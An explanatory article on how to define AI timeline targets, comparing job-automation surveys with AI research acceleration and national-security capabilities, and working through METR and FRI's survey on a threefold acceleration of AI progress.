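# AI timeline targets other than job automation: research acceleration and national-security capabilities

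## What a timeline target is and what it has to specify

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the world. Governments and companies use these forecasts to decide how soon they need laws or safeguards. Much of the argument about timelines concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The term has no agreed test. One forecaster may mean a program that could hold an office job, and another may mean an economy in which machines do every job more cheaply than people. If the first predicts AGI in ten years and the second in thirty, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the future or are dating different events until each of them names the event.

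A timeline target is the event whose date a forecast tries to predict. Forecasters have often asked when AI will automate jobs in general. The main alternatives are AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and AI with capabilities that matter to national security, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The research target appeals to forecasters because faster research would make later developments arrive sooner. As people usually word them, neither alternative is more definite than AGI, though both sound more definite.

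### The parts of a target

The claim "AI will double the speed of AI research" leaves six things unspecified, so two people who bet on it could still disagree ten years later about who had won.

A target has to specify the quantity it measures. Research speed might mean experiments per month, code written, the efficiency of training methods or scores on tests, and these don't necessarily change together. The scale matters too. If the longest task an AI system can handle doubles every year, from one hour to two, then four, then eight, the yearly gain grows when counted in hours but stays constant when counted in doublings, so only the first count shows acceleration. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, takes the logarithm of a measure of this kind before looking for any change of pace, which amounts to counting doublings.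 A target also has to specify whether it dates when AI could do the work or when people actually use it to do the work, because slow adoption can separate the two by years.

"Double" also needs a baseline. It could be last year's pace, the pace in some fixed year, or the pace the same laboratory would manage today without AI. Even "without AI" needs a date, since researchers have used AI of some kind for years. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, an essay that proposes grading AI by how much it speeds up researchers' work, uses the AI systems publicly available in January 2023 as its baseline. When it compares AI with human experts, it assumes the experts are also limited to those systems, because an expert who hands all the work to an AI system is no longer a separate yardstick.

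A threshold of two is incomplete unless it also specifies whether it applies to one laboratory or the whole industry, and to the best project or the average. Thresholds of the form "the first time AI does X" are especially weak, because a fluke can satisfy them. For example, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book whose text came from a computer program called Racter, would meet a target of "first book by a machine" even though it reads largely as nonsense.

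A target also has to specify how long the change must last, which is easy to forget. A new training method can raise test scores once without changing the pace of progress afterward. The pace can then seem to have doubled when measured over the few months around the jump, even though it has hardly changed over three years. One of the curves that Epoch AI fits to its data has separate lines for reasoning models (those that work through intermediate steps before they answer) and older models, so that a jump in level can be distinguished from a change in slope.

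A target also has to specify whether AI must be the cause of the acceleration, since a laboratory may speed up because it hired people or bought chips. These causes can also affect one another. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. If the target names AI as the cause, someone has to estimate how much of the speedup came from AI. A target that leaves the cause out is easier to settle, but a laboratory could meet it by buying enough chips.

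Finally, a usable target names who will judge whether it has been met, the date of the judgement, and what happens if the evidence is missing or points both ways. AI companies hold most of that evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists internal productivity figures and records of code changes among the most informative data on AI's part in AI research, and notes that the laboratories own them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine non-public evidence. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers of the public version cannot repeat the judgement. Even reviewers with access may not reach a clear verdict. In METR's *Review of the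 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models was low, but they also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is too uncertain a finding to settle a bet on whether they had.

### What goes into AI research

"AI research" covers all the work of developing better AI, including engineering, and many writers call it AI R&D. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, break it into stages. Researchers think of ideas and choose which to pursue. They design experiments, which means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. They run the experiments and analyse the results, which suggest further ideas. When a method works in a small trial, the laboratory scales it up. A large training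 run uses many machines at once, and staff have to watch it for signs of failure and sometimes step in.

All this takes people's time, data and computing power, usually called compute. These inputs depend on one another. Tadepalli points out that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is of little use without researchers to decide what is worth running. So a large gain at one stage may produce a small gain overall. Suppose a project needs a week of coding and then a three-week training run. If AI cuts the coding to a day, that stage goes seven times as fast, but the whole project goes only about 1.3 times as fast, taking 22 days instead of 28. METR (2026) similarly notes that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

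The stages themselves may also change. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the work, people may shift towards checking that experiments were sound. AI could then meet a target that lists today's tasks after the job itself has changed.

Progress in AI comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods, and forecasters often want both in one number. They use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms:

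- Training compute doubles, and the algorithms become twice as efficient.
- Effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4.

The resulting model should be about as capable as one from a training run four times as large that used the old algorithms. The second factor can't be measured directly, so researchers have to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same result.

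### Four quantities that people confuse

"AI is speeding up AI research" can refer to at least four different numbers. The automation share is the fraction of AI research work that AI does without human help. Labour uplift is how many times faster human researchers would have to work, without AI, to match what they now get done with it. The progress multiplier is the rate of algorithmic progress with AI's help divided by what that rate would be at the same time without it. Progress acceleration is the present rate of overall capability progress divided by its rate in a stated earlier period.

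A hypothetical laboratory shows how far apart they can be. Two years ago it used no AI in its research. Its algorithmic efficiency and training compute each doubled once a year, so its effective compute doubled twice a year. Today AI does half of the research work without human help, measured by the hours a person would have needed. The staff spend all their time on the other half, so the laboratory gets through twice as much work as before. But experiments still have to wait for the same chips, and algorithmic progress has risen only to 1.2 doublings a year. Without AI it would have slowed to 0.8, because the easy ideas have already been found. Training compute still doubles once a year, so effective compute now goes through 2.2 doublings a year.

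| Quantity | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Automation share | Work AI does alone, out of all research work | 50% |
| Labour uplift | Speed the staff would need without AI, against their normal speed | 2 |
| Progress multiplier | Algorithmic progress today with AI (1.2) and without it (0.8) | 1.5 |
| Progress acceleration | Overall progress now (2.2) and two years ago (2.0) | 1.1 |

A laboratory could truthfully announce that AI does half its research and has doubled its staff's output, even if progress is only 10% faster than before.

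The automation share does not count work that people and AI do together. A researcher who works twice as fast with an AI assistant, but never leaves it to work alone, has a labour uplift of 2 and an automation share of zero. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* makes this objection to tests of autonomous research, arguing that a laboratory can get much faster by training AI on the separate chores that take up its researchers' time, long before any system can complete a project on its own.

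Labour uplift gets closer to what a laboratory gains, but people mean different things by it. In a survey of people who use AI tools, METR (2026) distinguished speed, the difference in how long tasks take, from value, which covers what a worker's team or managers would find valuable. Uplift also depends on which tasks are measured. Suppose a researcher used to draw one chart a week, and AI makes charts so quick to produce that she now draws twenty. The time saved is small on her old week's work but enormous on her new week's work, since twenty charts by hand would have taken days. The gain in value lies somewhere between, because most of the extra charts were never worth drawing by hand. METR (2026) gives the general ordering in a note on how people reallocate their time. Uplift on old tasks should be no greater than uplift in value, which should be no greater than uplift on new tasks.

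*A breakdown of AI capability levels* tries to resolve this by defining "Y times" to mean that AI helps the company as much as having its employees run Y times faster would. The definition assumes that the company can spend as much on running AI as it spends on salaries and has had perhaps six months to adapt. The essay distinguishes this labour uplift from the speedup in overall progress, and gives a rough guess that a labour uplift of 3 would make overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

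One reader objected that, by the essay's wording, a fairly modest AI system may already have more than doubled the labour. Companies use AI systems to generate training data and to grade the output of models in training, and employees working twice as fast without those systems might not have been able to build the same models at all. The essay's author answered that the measure covers only work that employees would otherwise do, or typically do, and conceded that this made it less precise. This restriction also means that an AI system that mass-produced training exercises might speed up progress enormously but barely count as labour uplift. The author suggested accepting either a doubling of ordinary labour or overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast. That would cover the reader's case, but two quite different situations could then meet the target.

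The most consequential confusion is between progress acceleration and the progress multiplier. Acceleration compares the current pace of progress with the past pace, while the multiplier compares it with the pace the same laboratory would have today without AI. In the invented laboratory, acceleration is 1.1 and the multiplier is 1.5, and both figures are correct. Such a gap can arise because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes, more automation may be needed just to maintain the existing pace.

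Acceleration can also exceed the progress multiplier. If the laboratory buys more chips solely for its final training runs, so that training compute doubles twice a year, overall progress rises from 2.0 to 3.2 doublings a year, an acceleration of 1.6. The progress multiplier stays at 1.5. Without the AI, progress would still run at 2.8 doublings a year, 1.4 times the old pace.

The two comparisons need different evidence. Researchers with good records can measure the past and present rates, but they have to infer the rate that would have occurred without AI from experiments, interviews or an economic model, so flaws in the method affect the answer. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's work at Anthropic asked separately whether the growth of internal capabilities had accelerated and how much of that was attributable to AI.

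### Two yardsticks for capability

Measuring whether progress is accelerating requires a scale that stays usable from year to year. A single benchmark (a standard test of AI) does not last, because models soon score close to full marks.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. (Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI.) For a mathematics index on a comparable scale, Epoch AI uses a statistical model in which the chance that a system answers a question correctly is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Here θ is the system's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. Fitting all the results together puts easy and hard tests on one scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5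 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the mathematics index to match the ECI. Because the units are arbitrary, it makes sense to compare points gained per year, but not to call one model 15% more capable than another. The ECI leaves out whatever its benchmarks do not test, and Epoch AI warns that the evidence leans towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. A point on the index also does not correspond to any fixed amount of useful research.

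METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR originally pooled three sets of tasks, from software chores of a few seconds to research problems on which most experts make headway in eight hours, and measured difficulty by the time an expert needs. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes. The same model has a shorter horizon at 80%, so a target that omits the success rate is incomplete. The measure provides little information about work outside software or work that no automatic test can score. Even in software, passing a test can overstate the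 quality of the work. METR's *Notes* include a study in which software maintainers would have rejected much of the AI-written code that had passed its tests.

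## Job automation as the target, and the reasons to replace it

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do people's jobs. Its survey uses two targets that mean almost the same thing, but the researchers' answers for the two differ by decades.

### Two wordings of one question

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other target, full automation of labour, is defined by occupations instead of tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the 2023 survey's wording, in which an occupation becomes fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more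 cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". Respondents are told to ignore any part of a job where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The respondents expect full automation of labour far later than HLMI, though it should arrive no later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation too. The dates in this table are the years by which the respondents' combined forecasts give a 50% chance.

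| Year of the answers | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The HLMI dates and both dates for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest survey. The earlier dates for full automation come from the two papers.

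These gaps are between different people's answers, not contradictions by any one respondent. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants were asked about HLMI and others about full automation, and the steps leading up to the two questions differed. The 774 people asked about full automation in 2023 first estimated when four occupations would become automatable (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then thought of an occupation that would be among the last. Having a hard case in mind when they estimated a date for full automation may have pushed their answers later.

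The essay *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* considers whether high initial costs, legal constraints or a preference for human workers could delay full automation beyond HLMI, and concludes that the lag should be short. Even a short lag may be too much to allow for, because both definitions already require the machines to be cheaper than people, and the instructions exclude adoption, which is what legal limits on using a machine affect. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked may contribute.

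The gap is much narrower at the early end of the forecasts. In 2023 the respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. These dates are ten years apart, compared with 69 years for the 50% dates. A government preparing for an early arrival would therefore get fairly similar advice from the two groups, even though their 50% dates fall in different centuries.

The form of the question changes the answer even when the target stays the same. AI Impacts asks half of its survey respondents how likely a milestone is by a given year, and the other half by what year the milestone has a given probability. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post about a forecasting model, cites "huge framing effects" from this choice as a reason not to rely on the survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023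 answers, advises against quoting the median year alone. The simplest summary it recommends is that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

The newest round is also older than its publication date suggests. AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, but researchers answered the survey in December 2024. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws. The 2042 date therefore comes mostly from academic researchers, who answered before any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 came out.

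### Easier and harder definitions

Researchers have tried to fix the wording in other surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The survey took its tasks from O\*NET, a database of occupations, and left out those that law or custom reserves for people. This definition holds the list of tasks and the human standard constant, and one hard task can't delay the date. It also drops the condition about cost, so a system too expensive for anyone to use could meet it.

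By contrast, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), counts AI as AGI only if it is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI questioned experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments on general questions. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

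Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. An expert who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would reach 50% some years later. Quoting 2050 without the condition overstates the experts' confidence.

Some researchers think that AGI, more loosely defined, already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a poll of 103 researchers that the website Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% of the researchers said that such a system existed. The poll was small and is weak evidence of what the field believes. But someone could plausibly accept that today's AI does "a wide range"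 of tasks at that level and still expect to wait decades for AI to automate "every occupation".

Bundling several achievements into one target causes a similar problem. FRI asked its panel about a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP* puts the average expert's probability for this scenario at 23%, though a reader argued that the summary significantly misreported the answers. The four achievements could arrive years apart, and nobody could then say in which year the scenario came true.

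### Why the date may come too late to help

If a target requires every occupation to be automatable, its date depends on the slowest one. If each of 100 occupations had an independent 99% chance of being automatable by 2050, the chance that all of them would be is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The true figure would be higher because real occupations are not independent, and one advance in robotics would help with many of them. But the forecast would still depend mostly on whichever jobs look hardest to automate, and those may have little to do with why anyone wanted a forecast.

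Many of the jobs that are hardest to automate are physical. HLMI requires machines that can repair a roof and look after a toddler more cheaply than people do. AI could be transforming software or finding weaknesses in a power company's network years before anyone builds a robot that meets that standard. FRI's definition avoids this problem by excluding physical occupations, but this omits a large part of the economy.

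Regulation and slow adoption cause a different kind of delay. A law may require a human doctor to sign a prescription, and a company may keep its staff because retraining everybody is inconvenient. The instruction to think about feasibility excludes such delays from the question. It also makes the event hard to confirm, because the usual evidence that a machine can do a job more cheaply is that employers start to use it, and that evidence gives the date of adoption rather than the date of feasibility.

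*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. The essay accepts that inertia, regulatory friction and entrenched interests could keep AI out of much of the economy even while the technology advances quickly. It suggests that adoption might lag until AI is radically superhuman, when the incentive to get around these barriers would become very strong. If so, employment figures could stay fairly steady until shortly before a large change.

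The most serious objection to using job automation to plan ahead concerns preparation time. Governments need time to write rules for testing AI systems, and companies need time to build safeguards. If those measures are meant for AI that can speed up its own development or help with an attack, the year when the last occupation becomes automatable is too late to use as a guide for when to start.

### Growth, revenue and employment

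Statistical offices publish economic statistics on a schedule and have no stake in a bet about AI, which makes these figures look more solid. In *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued against relying on statistics such as gross domestic product (GDP), which measures what an economy produces. He was more concerned with the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risks from AI lose most of their ability to do so. AI could change who holds power without first making the economy much larger, so that point could come before growth speeds up, and a forecaster who waited for growth would be warned too late.

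His argument shows that the date for growth and the date for a point of no return can differ, and that it is uncertain which will come first. Growth is still a useful target for some purposes. Someone planning a pension system, for example, should care more about growth than about a point of no return.

"Transformative AI" is an older attempt to define AI by its effects. It means AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It is hard to say how large that is, and the definition also leaves the date open. If one year's AI would remake the economy over ten years without further progress, and the next year's would do it in one, two careful forecasters could choose different years. One could choose the first year because its AI was already sufficient, and the other could choose the second because its AI would actually cause the change.

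AI companies' revenue is easier to count. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* starts from annual revenue of about $20 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of 2025, growing about 4.1-fold a year. Extrapolating that growth gives about $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The post gives this extrapolation some weight, but points out that earlier fast-growing technology sectors all levelled off. It also says that nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI. Revenue can rise because a company finds more customers for the same model, so even a correct revenue forecast would not show when AI will gain any particular ability.

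Employment targets are hard to interpret. A labour survey couldn't confirm that "AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable", because it counts people who are out of work now. Whether they could ever find work again depends on jobs that don't exist yet. A target of 50% unemployment would be easier to check, but a deep recession could bring it closer without any change in AI.

### The case for research acceleration

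In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed forecasting a particular kind of AI instead of AI's economic effects. He called it PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of something close enough to PASTA to be transformative at about 50% by 2060. The definition excludes jobs such as cooking and bus driving, but it still includes sciences that depend on slow physical experiments, such as biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow however quickly an AI system plans the next experiment.

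The proposal to forecast acceleration in AI research narrows Karnofsky's idea to one field, and requires AI to make the work substantially faster rather than do all of it. Its supporters expect AI to reach this target sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives reasons why AI companies may automate their own research before most other work. The research is mainly digital, and much of it has clear measures of success. A company that automated it would gain a large advantage over its rivals. The companies also know more about their own work, and have more data on it, than anyone else.

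There is stronger evidence that this has begun than that it will finish soon. The same paper describes research staff at leading AI companies who delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, including some who delegate all their coding. It says the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. But it also reports that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, still fails some research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve, and that success on benchmarks doesn't always make people more productive.

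The second reason is that faster research could bring other milestones forward. Suppose that AI able to do any office job is ten years away at the present pace. If AI doubles the pace of overall progress after two years, the remaining eight years of work take four, and the milestone arrives after six years in total. A speedup of only 1.1 times, as in the invented laboratory of the previous section, would bring it forward by less than nine months. The target should therefore specify how large the speedup is, because "AI is speeding up research" would be true in both cases.

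Published forecasts already depend heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the median date for full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model it replaced. It attributes the shift mainly to a better treatment of this speedup, and less to new data about AI. A wrong guess about the speedup can move every later date by years, which is a reason to measure it directly and to distrust those dates for now.

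The third reason is that the automation of AI research is easier to measure. Automation of the whole economy would happen in millions of workplaces, whereas the most important AI research happens in a few firms, which can count what their staff and AI systems do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, on which Anthropic has already rated its own research work. A national statistical office would need an enormous survey to rate every occupation this way.

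Research acceleration still isn't the right target for everyone. A security planner, for instance, may care about one dangerous capability regardless of the pace of research.

### What the critics answer

In *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research and development contributes less to economic growth than people tend to assume, and that using AI across all the ordinary work of the economy would be worth more than using it to automate research. They also doubt that AI will automate research early, because a researcher's job draws on many different abilities, and AI that could do all of it could probably do most other jobs as well. If they are right, full automation of research and broad automation of office work will arrive at about the same time, so forecasting the first gives little extra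 warning of the second.

The point about value can be true without settling which event to forecast, because a less valuable event can still give useful warning of a more important one. Their point about timing is stronger, but it applies only to AI that replaces researchers completely. AI could double the pace of research while people still chose the projects and checked the results, and that could happen well before it could do the whole job. How much warning this partial speedup gives depends on how long it comes before full automation, which nobody has yet measured.

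Faster research may also leave society much as it is for years. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow scenario in which the leading companies use AI wherever they can, but it only doubles the speed of the people looking for new ideas. The parts of their work that AI can't do limit the gain, and training new models keeps getting more complicated. In 2035, AI is as much a part of daily life as smartphones, and some job markets have changed a great deal, but society overall has not.

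The essay was written when OpenAI's o3 was new. In its slow scenario, agents, the AI systems that work through long tasks with little supervision, give mostly poor results for years. That part now looks wrong, since AI companies already give agents much of their research work. But the scenario still shows that a target of "twice as fast" can be met without the consequences that made people care about it. The forecasters FRI asked about a threefold acceleration disagreed about how much it would change society.

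Limited access to evidence is another weakness. The same essay calls the effect of AI on AI research probably the most important thing to watch, but doubts that anyone outside the leading laboratories will be able to see it. The practical advantage of studying a few firms would therefore go mainly to those firms and the people they let in. GDP and employment figures are poor guides to what AI can do, but they come from statistical offices with no commercial interest in AI.

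Changing the target also doesn't make people agree on whether the event has happened. In the Cybernews poll reported by Playtech, 26.2% of the researchers said that recursive self-improvement already existed, slightly more than said the same of AGI. The poll used the term for a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Another 35% expected it in three to 25 years. Some of these researchers may have disagreed about the facts, but many probably had different ideas of how much "help" counts.

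Part of the dispute about targets is whether it matters more that people can check a target or that it dates what they care about. Someone deciding when safety research must be finished may want to know when AI could take control from humanity, or when it will have doubled the worldwide pace of technological progress. These events could come years apart, and people might argue for a long time over whether either had happened. AI able to replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs is a more definite target, but forecasters would also have to estimate how long before or after the real deadline it would arrive. That gap may also depend on the last 1% of jobs, which people might keep because of legal responsibility or personal trust, neither of which is related to the danger.

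The same choice arises with research acceleration. An outside auditor could count the share of a laboratory's code that AI writes, but that share may be a poor guide to how soon more powerful systems will arrive. The progress multiplier bears directly on that date, but an auditor can't simply count it. One way to handle the conflict is to ask forecasters for the date of an event that a named judge can confirm, and for how long before or after that event they expect the consequence that matters. If the forecast fails, people can find out whether the forecasters misjudged the technology or its effects.

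## The threefold-acceleration question put to experts and superforecasters

METR already had ways to test AI on research tasks, but people who accepted the same test result disagreed about what it implied for the pace of AI progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published with FRI in August 2025, reports a small survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. They rated the chance that AI progress would soon run three times as fast as it used to, and said how particular test results would change their estimates and how they expected the acceleration to affect society. Because these were separate questions, the answers show whether the forecasters disagreed about the chance of acceleration or about its consequences.

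### What the question requires

The forecasters estimated the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. If it grew by a factor of *g* a year over those six years, it grew by *g*^6 in total. The same growth in two years requires a factor of *g*^3 a year, because (*g*^3)^2 = *g*^6.

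Suppose *g* was 8, with training compute growing fourfold each year and algorithms becoming twice as efficient.

- Over the six years, effective compute grew by a factor of 8^6 = 262,144.
- To match that in two years, it has to grow by a factor of 8^3 = 512 each year.
- Counted in doublings, the pace rises from three a year to nine, so a year's worth of the old progress takes four months.

"Threefold" therefore refers to the number of doublings. A reader who instead tripled the yearly factor, from 8 to 24, would calculate two-year growth of 24^2 = 576, which is about 455 times too small.

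The value of *g* is uncertain. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects estimates of the software part alone. The estimates for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, range from almost no gain to about a tenfold gain a year at fixed compute. A threefold acceleration would mean 64-fold growth a year if *g* were 4, and 1,000-fold growth if it were 10. Settling the question would require choosing a value for *g*, though forecasters can answer it without one.

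The dates make the question harder to satisfy than its nickname suggests. If the two-year period must end before 2029, it can begin no later than January 2027. Suppose progress stays at three doublings a year throughout 2027 and then triples at the start of 2028. The two years would contain 3 + 9 = 12 doublings, but the question requires 18. Reaching 18 would take 15 doublings in 2028, five times the old pace. A forecaster could therefore be confident that progress will triple in 2028 and still be right to give this question a low probability.

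METR also describes the acceleration informally as the improvement of the past three years, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year. That changes the baseline to roughly late 2022 through mid-2025. If progress averaged three doublings a year in the formal baseline period and four in the informal one, the formal question would require nine doublings a year and the informal version twelve. Anyone who answered with the informal version in mind could therefore have been forecasting a harder event.

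### When two models perform equally well

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train the human brain, and used effective compute to forecast when AGI would arrive, with a median of 2050. METR and FRI's later survey used effective compute to ask about the pace of progress instead.

Their definition measures algorithmic progress by how many times more compute a team would have needed to match a later model using the algorithms available when developers built an earlier one. The team gets about three months to adapt to the larger compute budget. Methods tuned for a small training run often need adjustment in a much larger one, and without this time the comparison could count routine tuning as algorithmic progress.

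Someone still has to decide when the two models perform equally well. Researchers have often used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is precise and takes little computation, but METR rejected it because it misses the gains from newer kinds of post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Post-training can turn a model into a reasoning model that solves much harder mathematics problems but is no better at predicting text. A single benchmark wouldn't work either, because none suits two models that are far apart in ability.

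METR and FRI instead asked forecasters to imagine a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. Two models of equal value would count as having the same performance. This definition can cover almost any kind of improvement, including kinds nobody had thought of at the time of the survey.

However, economic value also depends on things outside the model. A coding system may become more valuable because companies have learned to organise work around it, even if the system hasn't changed. The panel would have to separate that gain from gains in ability, so part of the adoption problem with job-automation targets remains.

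The panel would also have to judge models that nobody has built. To measure growth from 2018 to 2024 directly, it would need to estimate how large a training run using the methods of early 2018 would have to be to match the best model of early 2024. Perhaps no run would be large enough, in which case the baseline would have no finite value. The panel could avoid this by estimating growth one year at a time and multiplying the results, but the total might differ from the direct comparison.

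### How test results changed the forecasts

The table gives the median probability of a threefold acceleration, first unconditionally and then assuming AI had reached a particular research milestone.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI scores above human level on day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
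| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some much more sceptical than the experts |

When they considered the components of effective compute separately, both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate significantly and post-training was the most likely component to accelerate rapidly.

The month-long projects reduced the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters moved. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The experts may have hardly moved because they already expected AI to succeed at the projects, or because they thought success would reveal little about the pace of progress. The reason matters because experts who were almost sure AI would succeed might lower their forecasts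 a great deal if it failed.

The superforecasters' medians also suggest an upper limit on how likely they thought the milestone was. Someone who gives acceleration an 8% chance overall, and an 18% chance if AI succeeds at the projects, can give that success at most a 44% chance (8 divided by 18), because otherwise the cases in which AI succeeds would alone push the overall probability above 8%. By the same reasoning, an expert who held the experts' median views would have to put the chance of a consensus that AI can replace researchers below 40%. These limits apply to a hypothetical person who holds both medians, and it's possible that no participant gave both answers.

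The day-long tasks came from *RE-Bench*, a benchmark of seven research-engineering problems that human experts had attempted in eight-hour sessions. Many participants already expected AI to reach the top of the benchmark by 2027, so a high score would not have surprised them. If a forecaster puts acceleration at 20% and is 90% sure that AI will get the high score, learning that it did would raise the acceleration forecast to only about 22% (20 divided by 0.9), even if acceleration were impossible without that score.

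Participants' comments give other reasons to discount the score. One gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching it but pointed out that the benchmark had a small, fixed set of tasks, so developers might fit their models to those tasks, even unintentionally. Another thought that faster AI research would depend heavily on novelty and open-ended planning, which the benchmark did not capture well.

METR sees the contrast between the day-long and month-long tasks as partial evidence that longer time horizons help predict whether AI can automate research. The evidence is only partial because the month-long projects were also more open-ended, and forecasters who changed their estimates may have been responding more to that than to the length of the work.

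The jump in the last row is more striking. The experts thought acceleration more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace researchers, but gave it only about a one-in-five chance if AI outperformed researchers on month-long projects. They evidently saw a large difference between doing a long project well and doing a researcher's whole job. Forecasters should therefore be careful about treating success on a benchmark of long projects as a sign that AI has automated research.

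All these figures come from very few people. The median of the eight experts' answers is the midpoint between the fourth- and fifth-highest, so one person changing their mind can move it. METR warns that some of the summary figures are fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR and FRI invited the experts for their technical research or AI forecasting experience, and METR says they do not represent AI experts in general. The survey is useful for identifying evidence that might change people's minds, but it is too small to establish what AI experts or superforecasters believe as groups.

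### The split over effects on society

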